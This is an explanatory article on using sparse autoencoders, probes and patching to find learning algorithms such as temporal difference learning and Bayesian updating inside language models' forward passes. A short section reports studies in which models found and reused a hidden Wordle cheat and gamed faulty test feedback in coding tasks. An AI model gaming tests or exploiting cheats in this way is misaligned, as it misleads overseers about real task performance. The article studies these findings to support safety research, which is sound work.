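# Using sparse dictionary features to identify learning algorithms running inside a forward pass

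## How a model learns from its prompt, and what a sparse dictionary shows

In-context learning is improvement at a task from information in the prompt, without any change to the model's weights. Large language models often handle a new case better after seeing a few worked examples, or a record of earlier attempts and their scores. Because the weights don't change, the procedure behind the improvement must run in the activations, the numbers the network computes anew for each text.

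A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Many of these directions correspond to something a person can name, such as a city or a kind of spelling mistake. Researchers have begun to ask whether SAEs can also identify a learning procedure as it runs, for example by finding directions that track an expectation or the error used to correct it.

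### Learning with frozen weights

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of open problems, counts both learning a new task and improving at a familiar one as in-context learning. For example, in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, a prompt describing a small game. The prompt offers two actions, Left and Right, sets the goal of collecting as many points as possible in each episode, and then gives a record of play. In episode 0 the player picks Left, sees an orange, picks Right and gets 5 points. In episode 1 the player picks Left, sees the orange again, picks Left and gets nothing. By episode 2 the text contains a good reason to pick Right on seeing the orange, and a model that now does so more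 often than at the outset has learned from its context. The model receives the reward only as text in the prompt, so the preference disappears if the record is removed.

The same effect appears in larger tasks. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) put every earlier answer and its numerical reward back into the prompt before asking the model for the next answer. The answers improved as more answers and rewards were added to the prompt, even when the same model had assigned the rewards.

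Several procedures could produce this kind of behaviour. The model could repeat whichever action appears next to the largest number, or average the points that followed each action. It could also keep an estimate of each action's value and update it after every outcome, as many textbook reinforcement learning algorithms do. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* describes a similar split in theories of in-context learning generally, between those in which training gives the model a stock of pattern-matching heuristics and those in which it builds into the weights a learning algorithm that runs on whatever the prompt contains. Distinguishing these possibilities requires examining the model's internal computation.

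### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

The transformer is the dominant architecture for language models. It reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its basic task is to predict the next one. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (8,192 of them in Llama 3 70B), and then passes the vectors through a stack of layers, 80 in that model. One such run from bottom to top is a forward pass. For each token the transformer keeps a vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the work of a layer in two steps, which in simplified notation are:

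h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the residual stream entering the layer and h″ is the stream leaving it. The MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, is a small network that processes each token's vector separately. Because both steps only add to the stream, its value at any depth is the original token vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. After the final layer, the model converts the last token's vector into a score for every possible next token.

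Attention moves information between tokens. Each layer has many attention heads, and each head computes three vectors from every token's residual stream: a query, a key and a value. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) explain their roles without equations in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. The query encodes what kind of information is relevant at the current token, the key encodes what kind a token offers, and the value carries the content. The head compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, turns the matches into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted mix of values to the current token's stream. In the game, a head could put most of its weight on the points that followed earlier choices after the orange, and so bring past rewards to the token where the model must choose.

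### Two orders of computation

A computation in a transformer can proceed up through the layers at one token or along the tokens of the context. Most descriptions of learning assume the second direction. An agent has an estimate, revises it when something happens, and carries the new estimate forward. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) writes this as sₜ = f(sₜ₋₁, xₜ), where sₜ is the state after step t and xₜ is the new input. Recurrent networks, an older design for sequences, have this form.

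A transformer can carry state from one token to the next only in a restricted way. As Beckmann and Queloz point out, an attention head at layer 3 can read only the layer-3 representations of earlier tokens. Lower layers at later tokens therefore can't use what the model computes about a token at layer 20. If each new state depends on the last one, each must be computed in a deeper layer than the one before, until the layers run out. Mozer and colleagues illustrate the problem with a man who takes the day off, pulls out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. An earlier study of Gemma 2 9B had found that the model settles on the "river bank" reading only in its deep layers. The shallow layers at later tokens don't have access to that reading, so the model can answer a question about a cash machine as if the man had gone to a financial bank. Writing intermediate results out as text avoids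 this limit, since each written token is fed back in at the first layer.

Often, though, no chain is needed, because attention can read all the earlier tokens at once. Suppose the game is noisier, and the same choice has paid 5, then 0, then 4 points. A learner that keeps a running average starts with an estimate of 5. The 0 is 5 below that estimate, so the learner lowers it by half the difference, to 2.5. The 4 is 1.5 above the new estimate, so the learner raises it by a third of the difference, to 3. An attention head that weights the three rewards equally gets (5 + 0 + 4)/3 = 3 in a single step. Both procedures give the same estimate and would lead to the same choice, but only the first computes prediction errors. Beliefs about a hidden cause can be updated in a similar way. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) derives a form of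 updating suited to attention, in which the estimate starts from a prior and adds a separate contribution for each past token, all in parallel.

A transformer may lack a state that its conversation seems to require. Mozer and colleagues asked Gemini 3 (Fast) to think of a number between 1 and 100 and to reply "higher" or "lower" to guesses. It answered "lower" to 60, "lower" to 41 and "higher" to 70, which no number satisfies. The model could have avoided this contradiction either by choosing a number and holding it or by carefully rereading its own replies, so consistent answers would not have shown which it had done.

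### What a sparse autoencoder computes

The obvious way to look for a running estimate would be to inspect single neurons, but most neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition. A model represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, which works tolerably well so long as few of them are active at once. An SAE tries to undo the overlap. Let x be the residual stream vector at one token. In its basic form the SAE computes

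z = ReLU(Ax + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

and training adjusts A, b, D and c to minimise, on average over many tokens,

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first line, the encoder, applies a linear map followed by ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Its output z has one entry for each direction in the dictionary. The second line, the decoder, rebuilds x by adding up the columns of D, each multiplied by its entry in z. A feature is one of these directions together with how strongly it is active at a given token. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical range of 16,384 to 262,144 features, of which usually fewer than 1% are active on a given input.

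The two terms of the loss conflict. The first is the reconstruction error, and minimizing it alone could produce a dense code in which thousands of features each contribute a little. The second adds up the sizes of the entries in z, which penalizes every active feature, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Counting the active features would be more direct, but as Barez and colleagues explain, the count has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't use it. Designers also usually fix the columns of D at unit length. Otherwise the network could shrink the entries of z and lengthen the columns to compensate, which would lower the penalty without making the code sparser.

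Two details affect the search for a learning variable, meaning a quantity that a learning algorithm keeps or computes. First, the penalty makes the values of active features too small, which matters more for an estimate than for a concept that is simply present or absent. Later designs avoid this, one of them by keeping the k largest entries and setting the rest to zero. Second, a ReLU feature cannot be negative, but an error can. A signed error would need either a pair of features, one for outcomes better than expected and one for worse, or a single feature with a raised baseline.

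The loss is also a plain average over tokens, so shuffling the training tokens doesn't change it, and nothing in it ties the code at one token to the code at the next. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) formally sets out this assumption of independence over time. An SAE can still capture information from earlier tokens, because the vector x at a late token can contain whatever attention has gathered from them. If the model has written an estimate into x, a dictionary can in principle pick it out.

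### How a feature gets its label

Training produces directions, called features, that have numbers but no names. To name a feature, researchers run the model over a large body of text, collect the passages where the feature is most active, and look for what they share. Kim and colleagues give two simple examples: a feature active on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra" relates to mathematics, and one active on "freind", "adress" and "recieve" relates to typing errors. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) extracted many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer, and researchers then applied the method to large models. The best-known example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Beckmann and Queloz recount that it responded to pictures of the bridge and to mentions of it in several languages, and that the model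 described itself as the bridge when researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum.

With dictionaries this large, language models now do most of the labelling. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) recorded activations over 10 million tokens of text. For each feature, they gave a second model 40 snippets of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked, and had it propose a label. They then tested whether a scoring model could use the label to distinguish texts that activate the feature from texts that do not.

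This procedure favours concepts that stay fixed. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a reusable unit of information identifiable across different contexts. A set of unrelated snippets is a good test for such concepts, but a poor one for anything whose meaning lies in a longer stretch of text. Paulo and colleagues expected their pipeline to miss features active over longer contexts and left them for later work. They also tried labelling features by their effect on the output, which worked for one feature that made the model produce words about reputation but had no simple description in terms of inputs. This method allows more features to be labelled, but it measures an effect on the next few words, not on what the model predicts fifty tokens later. The dictionaries may add to the bias. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2026) argue in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* that standard SAEs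 often recover only token-specific or highly local concepts.

A feature for Paris can be recognised from a few dozen snippets about the Louvre, the Seine or the French capital, because it stands for the same thing in all of them. A feature that tracks prediction error in the game is harder to recognise. At the words "You get 5 points", the error is zero after a run of fives but close to 5 after a run of zeros. A 32-token snippet holds little more than one episode, so a labelling model would see near-identical texts with very different activations, and might reasonably call the feature noisy or label it "points in a game". The snippet also ends too early to show whether later estimates change because of the error, which they must if it is to act as an error signal. To recognise such a feature, a researcher has to work out independently what the error should be at each token, find a feature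 that follows it, and then check its downstream effects.

### Why the difference matters in use

Learning from the prompt matters for safety because a model that does it can behave differently late in a session from how it behaved in testing. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) noted that behaviour can in some sense change during inference, without further training, and that the change may be unwanted even when the model has only located a behaviour it already had.

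Recent agents provide examples of learning from the prompt. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played ten games of Wordle in a row, with memory carried over between games and the solution hidden where a model could find it. Three models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each played 20 of these series. They often took several games to discover the cheat, but once a model had used it, it almost always used it again. *COBALT* (2026) found many cases of in-context reward hacking in programming tasks, where models adapted their code to faulty test feedback without any parameter updates. Neither result shows what changed inside the models. A model would repeat the cheat if it had raised its estimate of the value of cheating, or if it was copying its last successful move from the transcript. The two kinds of model could behave differently once cheating stopped being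 rewarded, because the first would have an estimate to revise.

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* argues that not knowing how in-context learning works makes it hard to predict how it will alter a model in deployment, including whether it will bypass safeguards. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that understanding a model's values or goals, meaning the internal mechanisms that determine its plans and actions, should make its behaviour easier to predict across many contexts. A more speculative worry is mesa-optimisation, in which training produces a model that runs its own optimiser with its own objective. In small models, the evidence in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* points to a simpler main mechanism, induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and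 copy what came after it. It is harder to establish whether large models also learn by revising estimates, partly because, as Barez and colleagues note, most methods for tracing a computation explain the choice of one token, and behaviour that unfolds over many tokens remains difficult to follow.

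## What traces a learning algorithm should leave in the activations

A learner that works by revising an estimate stores the estimate, compares it with new evidence, changes it according to the result, and later uses the new estimate to act or as the starting point for the next revision. If a language model learns this way from its prompt, its activations should contain the estimate before the evidence arrives, then a quantity computed from the estimate and the evidence, and then a new estimate. The model's later outputs should depend on the new estimate.

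Anand, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Latent Contexts Enable Efficient Online Learning in Transformers*, give a formal version for a learner that predicts and receives feedback in rounds:

ŷₜ = G(zₜ, xₜ)

zₜ₊₁ = U(zₜ, xₜ, ξₜ)

Here zₜ is the stored state, xₜ the current input, ŷₜ the prediction and ξₜ the feedback. G describes how the learner uses its state, and U describes how it compares the prediction with the feedback and changes the state. The state is sufficient if the past affects the learner only through it. Two histories that lead to the same state then produce the same predictions and updates, given the same later inputs and feedback.

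A complete record of the past is also sufficient, but storing T rounds takes memory proportional to T, and rescanning the record every round takes total work proportional to T². With a state of fixed size, the total work is only proportional to T. A transformer can rescan the prompt through attention, so learning well from the prompt doesn't prove that it keeps a compact estimate.

### Three update rules

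Temporal difference (TD) learning revises Q-values. A Q-value is the expected discounted future reward of taking a given action in a given state. Demircan and colleagues, who found TD-like features in Llama, write the rule as:

δ = r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + αδ

The learner takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. The TD error δ is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value previously expected. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards, and the learning rate α sets how much of the error is added to the old value estimate. If γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts, and the update becomes the Rescorla-Wagner rule from research on animal learning.

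In the game with the orange, suppose all Q-values start at 0, with α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. In episode 0 the player picks Right at the orange and gets 5 points. The error is 5, and the value of Right at the orange rises to 2.5. In episode 1 the player picks Left at the start and sees the orange again. The player has received no points for this move, but the error is 0 + 0.9 × 2.5 − 0 = 2.25, because the orange now predicts points. The value of Left at the start rises to 1.125. A learner with γ = 0 would have no error at that moment, and a feature that tracked only the points would be inactive.

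Bayesian updating revises a belief state, a probability distribution over hidden causes, given everything observed so far. For a hypothesis h and new evidence x,

p(h | x) = p(x | h) p(h) / Σₕ′ p(x | h′) p(h′)

Bayes' rule multiplies the old belief by the likelihood of the evidence and rescales the result to sum to one. It contains no error term. For an unknown probability, such as a coin's chance of heads, the usual prior is a Beta distribution, Beta(a, b), which is uniform when a = b = 1. After k heads in n flips, it becomes Beta(a + k, b + n − k) (*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, 2025).

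A search for a belief in the activations has to allow for more than one scale, because the same belief can look quite different in other units. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) measures belief about a two-valued hidden cause in steps of λ = log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the reliability of a clue. Two clues that agree put the belief at +2λ or −2λ, and two that disagree return it to 0. If clues are right 80% of the time, one clue gives a probability of 0.8 and two agreeing clues give about 0.94. The second clue raises the probability much less than the first, although both change the log-odds by the same amount.

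The third rule is a gradient step on a squared error. Let v be an estimate of reward and let the loss be ½(r − v)². Its slope with respect to v is −(r − v), so a step downhill of size η gives

v ← v + η(r − v)

If the estimate is a weighted sum of inputs, v = w·x, the same reasoning gives w ← w + η(r − w·x)x, so each weight changes in proportion to the error times its input. For a single stored value, the gradient step and the TD update with γ = 0 are the same rule. TD learning with a positive γ also fits this form if we treat the target, r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′), as fixed during the step.

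### One sequence of rewards, several procedures

Bayesian updating looks less like the other two, but it can produce the same numbers. Suppose an action pays 1 with an unknown probability and 0 otherwise, the prior on that probability is uniform, and the rewards are 1, 1, 0. After k rewards in n trials the Bayesian mean is

m = (1 + k)/(2 + n)

The Bayesian learner's estimate starts at 0.5 and goes to 0.667, 0.75 and 0.6. A second learner does not use Bayes' rule. It stores one estimate, subtracts it from each reward, and adds a fraction of the difference to the estimate. The fraction is a third the first time, then a quarter, then a fifth.

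| Reward | Estimate before | Error | Fraction | Estimate after | By counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 | 1/3 | 0.667 | (1 + 1)/(2 + 1) |
| 1 | 0.667 | +0.333 | 1/4 | 0.75 | (1 + 2)/(2 + 2) |
| 0 | 0.75 | −0.75 | 1/5 | 0.6 | (1 + 2)/(2 + 3) |

The agreement holds for every sequence. After one more reward r, the Bayesian mean is (1 + k + r)/(3 + n). Since 1 + k = (2 + n)m, this equals ((2 + n)m + r)/(3 + n). That rearranges to m + (r − m)/(3 + n), which is the old estimate plus a fraction of the error.

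A model could compute the last column of the table without an old estimate or an error. It could count the rewards in the prompt whenever it needs an answer and get 0.6.

An observer could still find a prediction error in the counting model's activations. Suppose that just after the third reward they contain the reward, 0, and the new estimate, 0.6. The reward minus the estimate is −0.6, and multiplying by 5/4 gives −0.75, the error in the table. In general the factor is (n + 2)/(n + 1), where n is the number of trials including the latest, and it soon comes close to 1. A probe, a small supervised model trained to read a named quantity out of activations, could therefore recover the error almost perfectly, although the model never computed it. An SAE has a milder form of this problem, since its encoder can combine a reward and an estimate that the model itself never compares.

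A feature that tracks only the reward could also be mistaken for one that tracks the error. Across the three trials in the table, the reward and the error have a correlation of 0.99. Three trials are very few, but the correlation should be high whenever the estimate moves slowly, because the error is then roughly the reward minus a constant.

Changing the step size separates some of these procedures. A learner that always moves its estimate a third of the way toward the latest reward ends at 0.519 after rewards of 1, 1, 0 and at 0.704 after 0, 1, 1, because recent rewards count for more. Plain counting gives 0.6 in both cases. But the fixed-step learner's estimate can also be computed in parallel, as a weighted sum. The weights are 1/3 for the latest reward, 2/9 for the one before it, 4/27 for the one before that, and 8/27 for the starting estimate, which again gives 0.519 after 1, 1, 0.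 An attention head that attends more to recent tokens could approximate those weights.

Neuroscientists have met the same ambiguity in experiments on dopamine, which many of them think signals reward prediction error (RPE), the difference between observed and expected reward. In *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning*, Qü, Tai and colleagues (2025) had five mice choose between two ports. One port gave water 75% of the time and the other never did, and the rewarded port switched without warning after 7 to 23 rewards. One of the models they fitted to the choices was purely Bayesian. It updates a belief about which port gives water without using a prediction error. To compare this model with the dopamine recordings, the researchers subtracted its expected reward from the observed reward and called the result a "pseudo-RPE". The pseudo-RPE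 predicted dopamine release better than the prediction errors that standard reinforcement learning models learn from. A close match between a signal and a prediction error is therefore compatible with a learner that updates in some other way.

### Marr's levels of analysis

The vision researcher David Marr (1982) gave the standard account of why this happens. He distinguished three levels at which one can understand an information-processing device. The top level, computational theory, covers what the device computes and why. The middle level covers how the device represents its inputs and outputs, and the algorithm that turns one into the other. The bottom level is the hardware.

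Marr's example is a cash register. At the top level it does addition, and he explains why addition is the right operation: buying nothing should cost nothing, reordering the goods or splitting them into two piles should not change the bill, and returning an item should cancel its price. These conditions define addition but leave open how the machine does it. It could work on decimal digits from right to left and carry, as a child does on paper, or it could use binary numbers.

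An earlier version of Marr's framework had four levels, with a separate one for mechanisms such as adders and memories. *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry* (Marr and Poggio) called the four "nearly independent". *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976) illustrated them with the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into frequencies. A digital computer can carry out this computation serially with the fast Fourier transform, and an optical device can carry out the same computation in parallel with a laser.

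The reward example has the same structure. At the top level, the task is to predict the next reward when a fixed unknown probability governs all of them, and with a uniform prior the answer is (1 + k)/(2 + n). The middle level is the algorithm that produces this answer. A serial algorithm could revise an estimate by its error, while a parallel one could count over the prompt. The bottom level consists of the layers and attention heads that carry out the algorithm. Researchers can learn about the top level from behaviour. Correlations between activations and learning variables provide some evidence about the middle level, but mainly about its representations. A researcher can therefore know exactly which function a model computes and which quantities can be read from its activations without knowing the algorithm's steps.

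Representations limit the choice of algorithm. Marr pointed out that Arabic numerals make it easy to see whether a number is a power of ten but hard to see whether it is a power of two, while binary numerals do the reverse. Similarly, log-odds make it easy to add evidence, and a stored mean makes it easy to subtract an expectation from a reward. Finding one of these in a model makes some algorithms more plausible than others. But Marr urged extreme caution in inferring algorithms from recordings of neurons, especially before knowing what information the system has to represent and what processes it has to run.

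Five tests follow from the example. The first three need only recorded activations, the fourth needs an intervention in the forward pass, and the fifth compares the whole explanation with competing ones.

### Does the feature track the variable?

The feature should track the values that a specified algorithm gives for the variable, but the reward example shows why a high correlation is weak evidence. A feature for error must still track the error after controlling for the reward, the current estimate, the position in the text and anything else correlated with the error.

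A good control holds the current reward fixed and varies the rewards that came before it. With a uniform prior, a reward of 1 gives a prediction error of 0.25 after rewards of 1, 1 and an error of 0.75 after rewards of 0, 0. A feature for reward should be equally active in both cases, while a feature for prediction error should be about three times as active in the second, after subtracting any baseline activity.

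Slow drift is a less obvious source of false positives. In *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018) examined reports that some neurons in the striatum, a brain region involved in learning from reward, represent the value of an action. They showed that even weak correlations over time in the recordings can make unrelated neurons look like value neurons. They also argued that the usual experiments could not separate the value of an action from other decision variables. A later paper, *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, also describes the problem with drift. Value estimates and neural activity both fluctuate slowly, so unrelated series can rise and fall together by chance.

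Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein checked for spurious correlations by pairing neural activity with behaviour from a different session. The equivalent for a language model is to correlate a feature with the value estimates from a different prompt. If the correlation is nearly as strong as with the right prompt, the feature is probably tracking something like position in the text. Researchers can also run a cleaner check on a language model than on an animal, by changing one early reward, keeping every other word the same, and running the model again.

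### Does it appear at the right token and layer?

An error cannot exist before the outcome that causes it. In the record of play, the estimate should already be present when the model reads "You get", the error should appear at or after the number of points, and the revised estimate should come after the error. Under TD learning, some errors should also move to earlier events. Once the orange predicts points, the word "orange" should produce an error of its own.

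The order of the layers matters too, since later tokens can use a result only at layers above the one that produced it. Suppose an error feature first appears at layer 30, but the revised estimate is already readable at layer 10 of the following tokens. That error cannot have produced the estimate, even if their values are consistent. The model must have computed the estimate another way, perhaps by averaging the rewards directly.

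A long prompt can also contain more observations than a model has layers. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) gave seven open-weight models sequences of 100 coin flips, in one condition with the whole sequence in a single prompt. The largest model, Llama 3 70B, has 80 layers, so updating its estimate for one flip per layer would cover only 80 flips. An estimate that reflects all 100 must therefore combine several flips within a layer, even though the equations for step-by-step learning process them one at a time.

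### Do successive values obey the update rule?

A learning variable has to be roughly right at each moment and also change by the right amount. If one feature carries the estimate and another carries the error, the change in the first divided by the value of the second should equal the learning rate. This ratio should fall from 1/3 to 1/4 to 1/5 for the Bayesian mean and stay constant for a learner with a fixed step size.

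Anand and colleagues state the strict version of this requirement. Let Φ be the code that turns a state of the algorithm into activations, and let U_θ be the update that the transformer performs. An exact implementation satisfies

U_θ(Φ(z), x, ξ) = Φ(U(z, x, ξ))

Encoding the algorithm's old state and letting the network update it must give the same result as applying the algorithm's update to that state and then encoding it. A corresponding condition applies to predictions. Real features will satisfy these conditions only approximately, but the encoding must stay the same at every step, because a researcher who fits a new readout each time could make almost any series of activations meet them.

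The condition also shows when a variable is missing. A mean of 0.6 can come from 2 rewards in 3 trials or from 5 in 8. One more reward raises the first to 0.667 but the second only to 0.636. The mean alone is therefore not a sufficient state, and a model that updates correctly must also have access to the number of trials or an equivalent, such as the step size. The model's answer alone does not show this because, as Samanta and colleagues note, the probability a model gives to heads on the next flip reveals only the mean of its belief, not the rest of the distribution.

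This test rules out features that only loosely resemble an estimate, such as a feature for the most recent reward. It can't rule out counting, because counting produces numbers that follow the same rule.

### Does changing the feature change later estimates correctly?

Procedures that agree on every sequence can still respond differently when their activations are changed. After the rewards 1, 1, the model's estimate is 0.75. Activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run with the one from another run, can change this stored estimate to 0.25, the value from a run that began 0, 0. If the third reward is 0, a model that revises its stored estimate then goes from 0.25 to 0.2, while a model that rereads the three rewards in the prompt still answers 0.6.

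A model that kept running totals instead of a mean would also output 0.2 if the patch replaced its totals. A researcher has to change the error itself to test whether it drives the revision. At the third reward, the error is −0.75. Setting it to 0 should leave the estimate at 0.75, and doubling it should move the estimate to 0.45. A model that works from totals or from the prompt should output 0.6 in both cases, even if a probe can decode the error perfectly from its activations.

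The breadth of the effect matters because many kinds of damage impair learning. A lesion, which sets a feature to zero during the forward pass, could make a model play badly because the feature helped it read numbers or remember the names of the actions. Removing a real error signal should have a narrower effect, leaving what the model has already learned intact but stopping further revision. This prediction depends on how the feature encodes the error. If a single SAE feature encodes positive and negative errors as values above and below a positive baseline, setting it to zero would affect the rest of the network as if the outcome were much worse than expected, and the model's estimate should fall.

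A failed intervention is harder to interpret. The model may store the same estimate in several places, or partly rebuild it from the prompt after the patch. An answer of 0.4 in the first experiment, halfway between 0.2 and 0.6, would suggest that the model partly carries the estimate forward and partly recomputes it from the prompt.

### Do rival models fail where it succeeds?

A rival model is a different procedure that could produce the same behaviour or the same correlations. Before comparing rivals on real data, it is worth checking whether the task can distinguish them. Qü and colleagues did this with eight models of the mouse task. They simulated choices from each model, fitted all eight to each simulated data set, and counted how often the model that generated the data fitted best. The simplest reinforcement learning model was easy to reject. The purely Bayesian model was hard to distinguish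 from a hybrid that combines Bayesian beliefs with learned values, and several of the more complex reinforcement learning models were hard to distinguish from one another.

The Bayesian models and the complex reinforcement learning models did about equally well on the real choices. The dopamine recordings separated them, partly because after several rewards in a row at the same port, the response to a further reward shrank but did not disappear. In reinforcement learning models that keep adjusting a value, the error approaches zero after such a run of rewards. In the Bayesian models, some error remains because the rewarded port might have switched. However, the recordings could not separate the purely Bayesian model from the hybrid, and only the hybrid uses an error to learn.

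For language models, the list of rival algorithms should include those that transformers are known to learn, as well as the textbook ones. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained small transformers on sequences in which each symbol depends on the one before, and found four kinds of solution. Some networks memorised the training sequences and others generalised, and within each group some used the frequencies of single symbols and others the frequencies of pairs. Two quite different mechanisms produced these four solutions.

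Competing algorithms can be easier to tell apart by their mistakes than by their successes. Marr observed that "different algorithms tend to fail in radically different ways" when pushed to their limits or deprived of information. He and Poggio had proposed two algorithms for matching the images from the two eyes, both based on the same computational theory. The evidence that ruled out the first and favoured the second came mainly from human perception.

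A proposed algorithm should reproduce the model's errors. In the coin task, Samanta and colleagues found that models' estimates usually moved in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Smaller models' estimates often stayed too close to 0.5, and larger models' estimates often moved too far towards 0 or 1. The smaller models could also give visibly different estimates for the same flips depending on whether the flips arrived in one prompt or one per turn, whereas an exact count would give the same estimate either way. If a feature fits the ideal Bayesian estimate better than it fits the estimate the model acts on, the model probably isn't using that feature to decide.

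## Small transformers built or trained to run a learning algorithm

Researchers do not know in advance which procedure a large language model runs on its prompt, so they have nothing independent to check a suspected error signal against. Small transformers provide such a check because researchers can set the weights by hand to make the forward pass carry out a chosen algorithm. They can also train a small transformer on a narrow task and compare the learned weights with the hand-set ones.

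### One gradient step in one attention layer

The best-studied task is linear regression. The prompt contains N examples, each an input xᵢ with its answer yᵢ, followed by a new input x. A hidden linear rule, different in every prompt, connects inputs and answers, and the model must give the answer for x. A single attention layer can do this by gradient descent, as von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues showed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022). Their layer uses linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, the function that turns matches into weights summing to one. Each token holds an input and its answer side by side. The squared error of a rule W on the examples is

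L(W) = (1/2N) Σᵢ ‖Wxᵢ − yᵢ‖²

Starting from W = 0, one gradient step of size η gives W₁ = (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢᵀ, so the prediction for x is

ŷ = W₁x = (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢ·x)

A linear attention head computes exactly this sum if x is the query, the xᵢ are the keys and the yᵢ are the values. The constant η/N is part of the layer's weights.

Suppose the hidden rule is y = 2x, η is 0.4, and the new input is 3. The layer computes W₁ = 0.2 × (2 + 8) = 2 from the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), and correctly predicts 6. If it is given (1, 2) twice instead, it computes W₁ = 0.2 × (2 + 2) = 0.8 and predicts 2.4. Ordinary least squares, which solves for the best-fitting rule directly, would predict 6 both times, so the second prompt distinguishes the two methods.

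The layer also subtracts the new rule's prediction from the answer in each example token, so in the second prompt both answers fall from 2 to 1.2. A second layer of the same design uses these remainders to take the next step. It raises W by 0.2 × (1.2 + 1.2) = 0.48, to 1.28, and the prediction rises to 3.84. A stack of K such layers takes K steps.

This is an exact learning algorithm, but its learning variables are in unexpected places. Each example's token stores the error on that example, which shrinks from layer to layer. The tokens store the effect of W on particular inputs, but not W itself. The transformer processes all the examples together, so no estimate changes from one example to the next along the prompt, and a researcher who looked only for that kind of change would miss the learning.

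Von Oswald and colleagues then trained a single linear attention layer on tasks with ten examples and ten-dimensional inputs. On 10,000 new tasks, its predictions almost exactly matched those of one gradient step with the best learning rate. Since the underlying algorithms could still differ, the researchers also compared weights. After a simple rescaling, the trained weights matched the hand-set ones, and a layer with the average of the two sets performed equally well. The trained layer also lost accuracy in the same way as gradient descent when the inputs were larger than in training. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023) explained the match in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* by proving that one gradient step is the best possible solution for one layer of linear attention on this kind of data.

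The algorithm was harder to identify in deeper models. They did better than plain gradient descent, and a variant that also transforms the inputs at each layer described them well. With five layers, the model's predictions agreed almost perfectly with the variant's, but averaging the trained and hand-set weights now made the loss worse, so this simple comparison of weights no longer worked.

### Reading intermediate results from regression models

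In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022), Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues kept the softmax and the MLPs. They trained transformers of up to 16 layers on linear regression and compared the predictions with those of textbook methods. One-layer models came closest to a single gradient step, though the match was not very good. Models with two to four layers came closest to ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. Models with eight or more layers matched ordinary least squares.

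When the researchers added noise to the answers, the predictions of a large model followed

w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

where X and Y collect the inputs and answers, and λ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the prior on w. This is ridge regression with a particular penalty, and it is also the exact Bayesian estimate for the problem. The predictions therefore can't show whether the model updates a belief or minimises a penalised error.

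The researchers trained probes to read two quantities from the activations: XᵀY, the sum of each input times its answer, and w, the least-squares weight vector. The probes could read XᵀY from about layer 7 and w from about layer 12, which is consistent with a calculation that uses XᵀY to obtain w. As a control, the researchers trained a model on data in which w never changed, so it had nothing to learn from the prompt. Probes on that model were much worse at recovering XᵀY.

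This is good evidence that the model computes these quantities, but it doesn't identify the algorithm, because gradient descent and ridge regression both use XᵀY. The researchers also didn't change either quantity to test whether the predictions changed accordingly. Small neural networks recovered both quantities from the activations more accurately than linear probes did, which suggests that the model encodes them nonlinearly, although a nonlinear probe may do some of the calculation itself. A sparse autoencoder's dictionary could therefore miss a quantity that is present in the activations but doesn't lie along a single direction.

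### TD errors as attention scores

Work on regression led to similar work on reinforcement learning. In *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024) studied policy evaluation, which means estimating how much reward to expect from each state under a fixed policy. They constructed weights that make linear attention run temporal difference (TD) learning on the experiences in the prompt. They then trained transformers across many tasks and found that in-context TD learning emerged, including in versions with softmax attention. They also showed theoretically that weights which already implement TD would, on average, keep doing so during training, but not that training would reach such weights.

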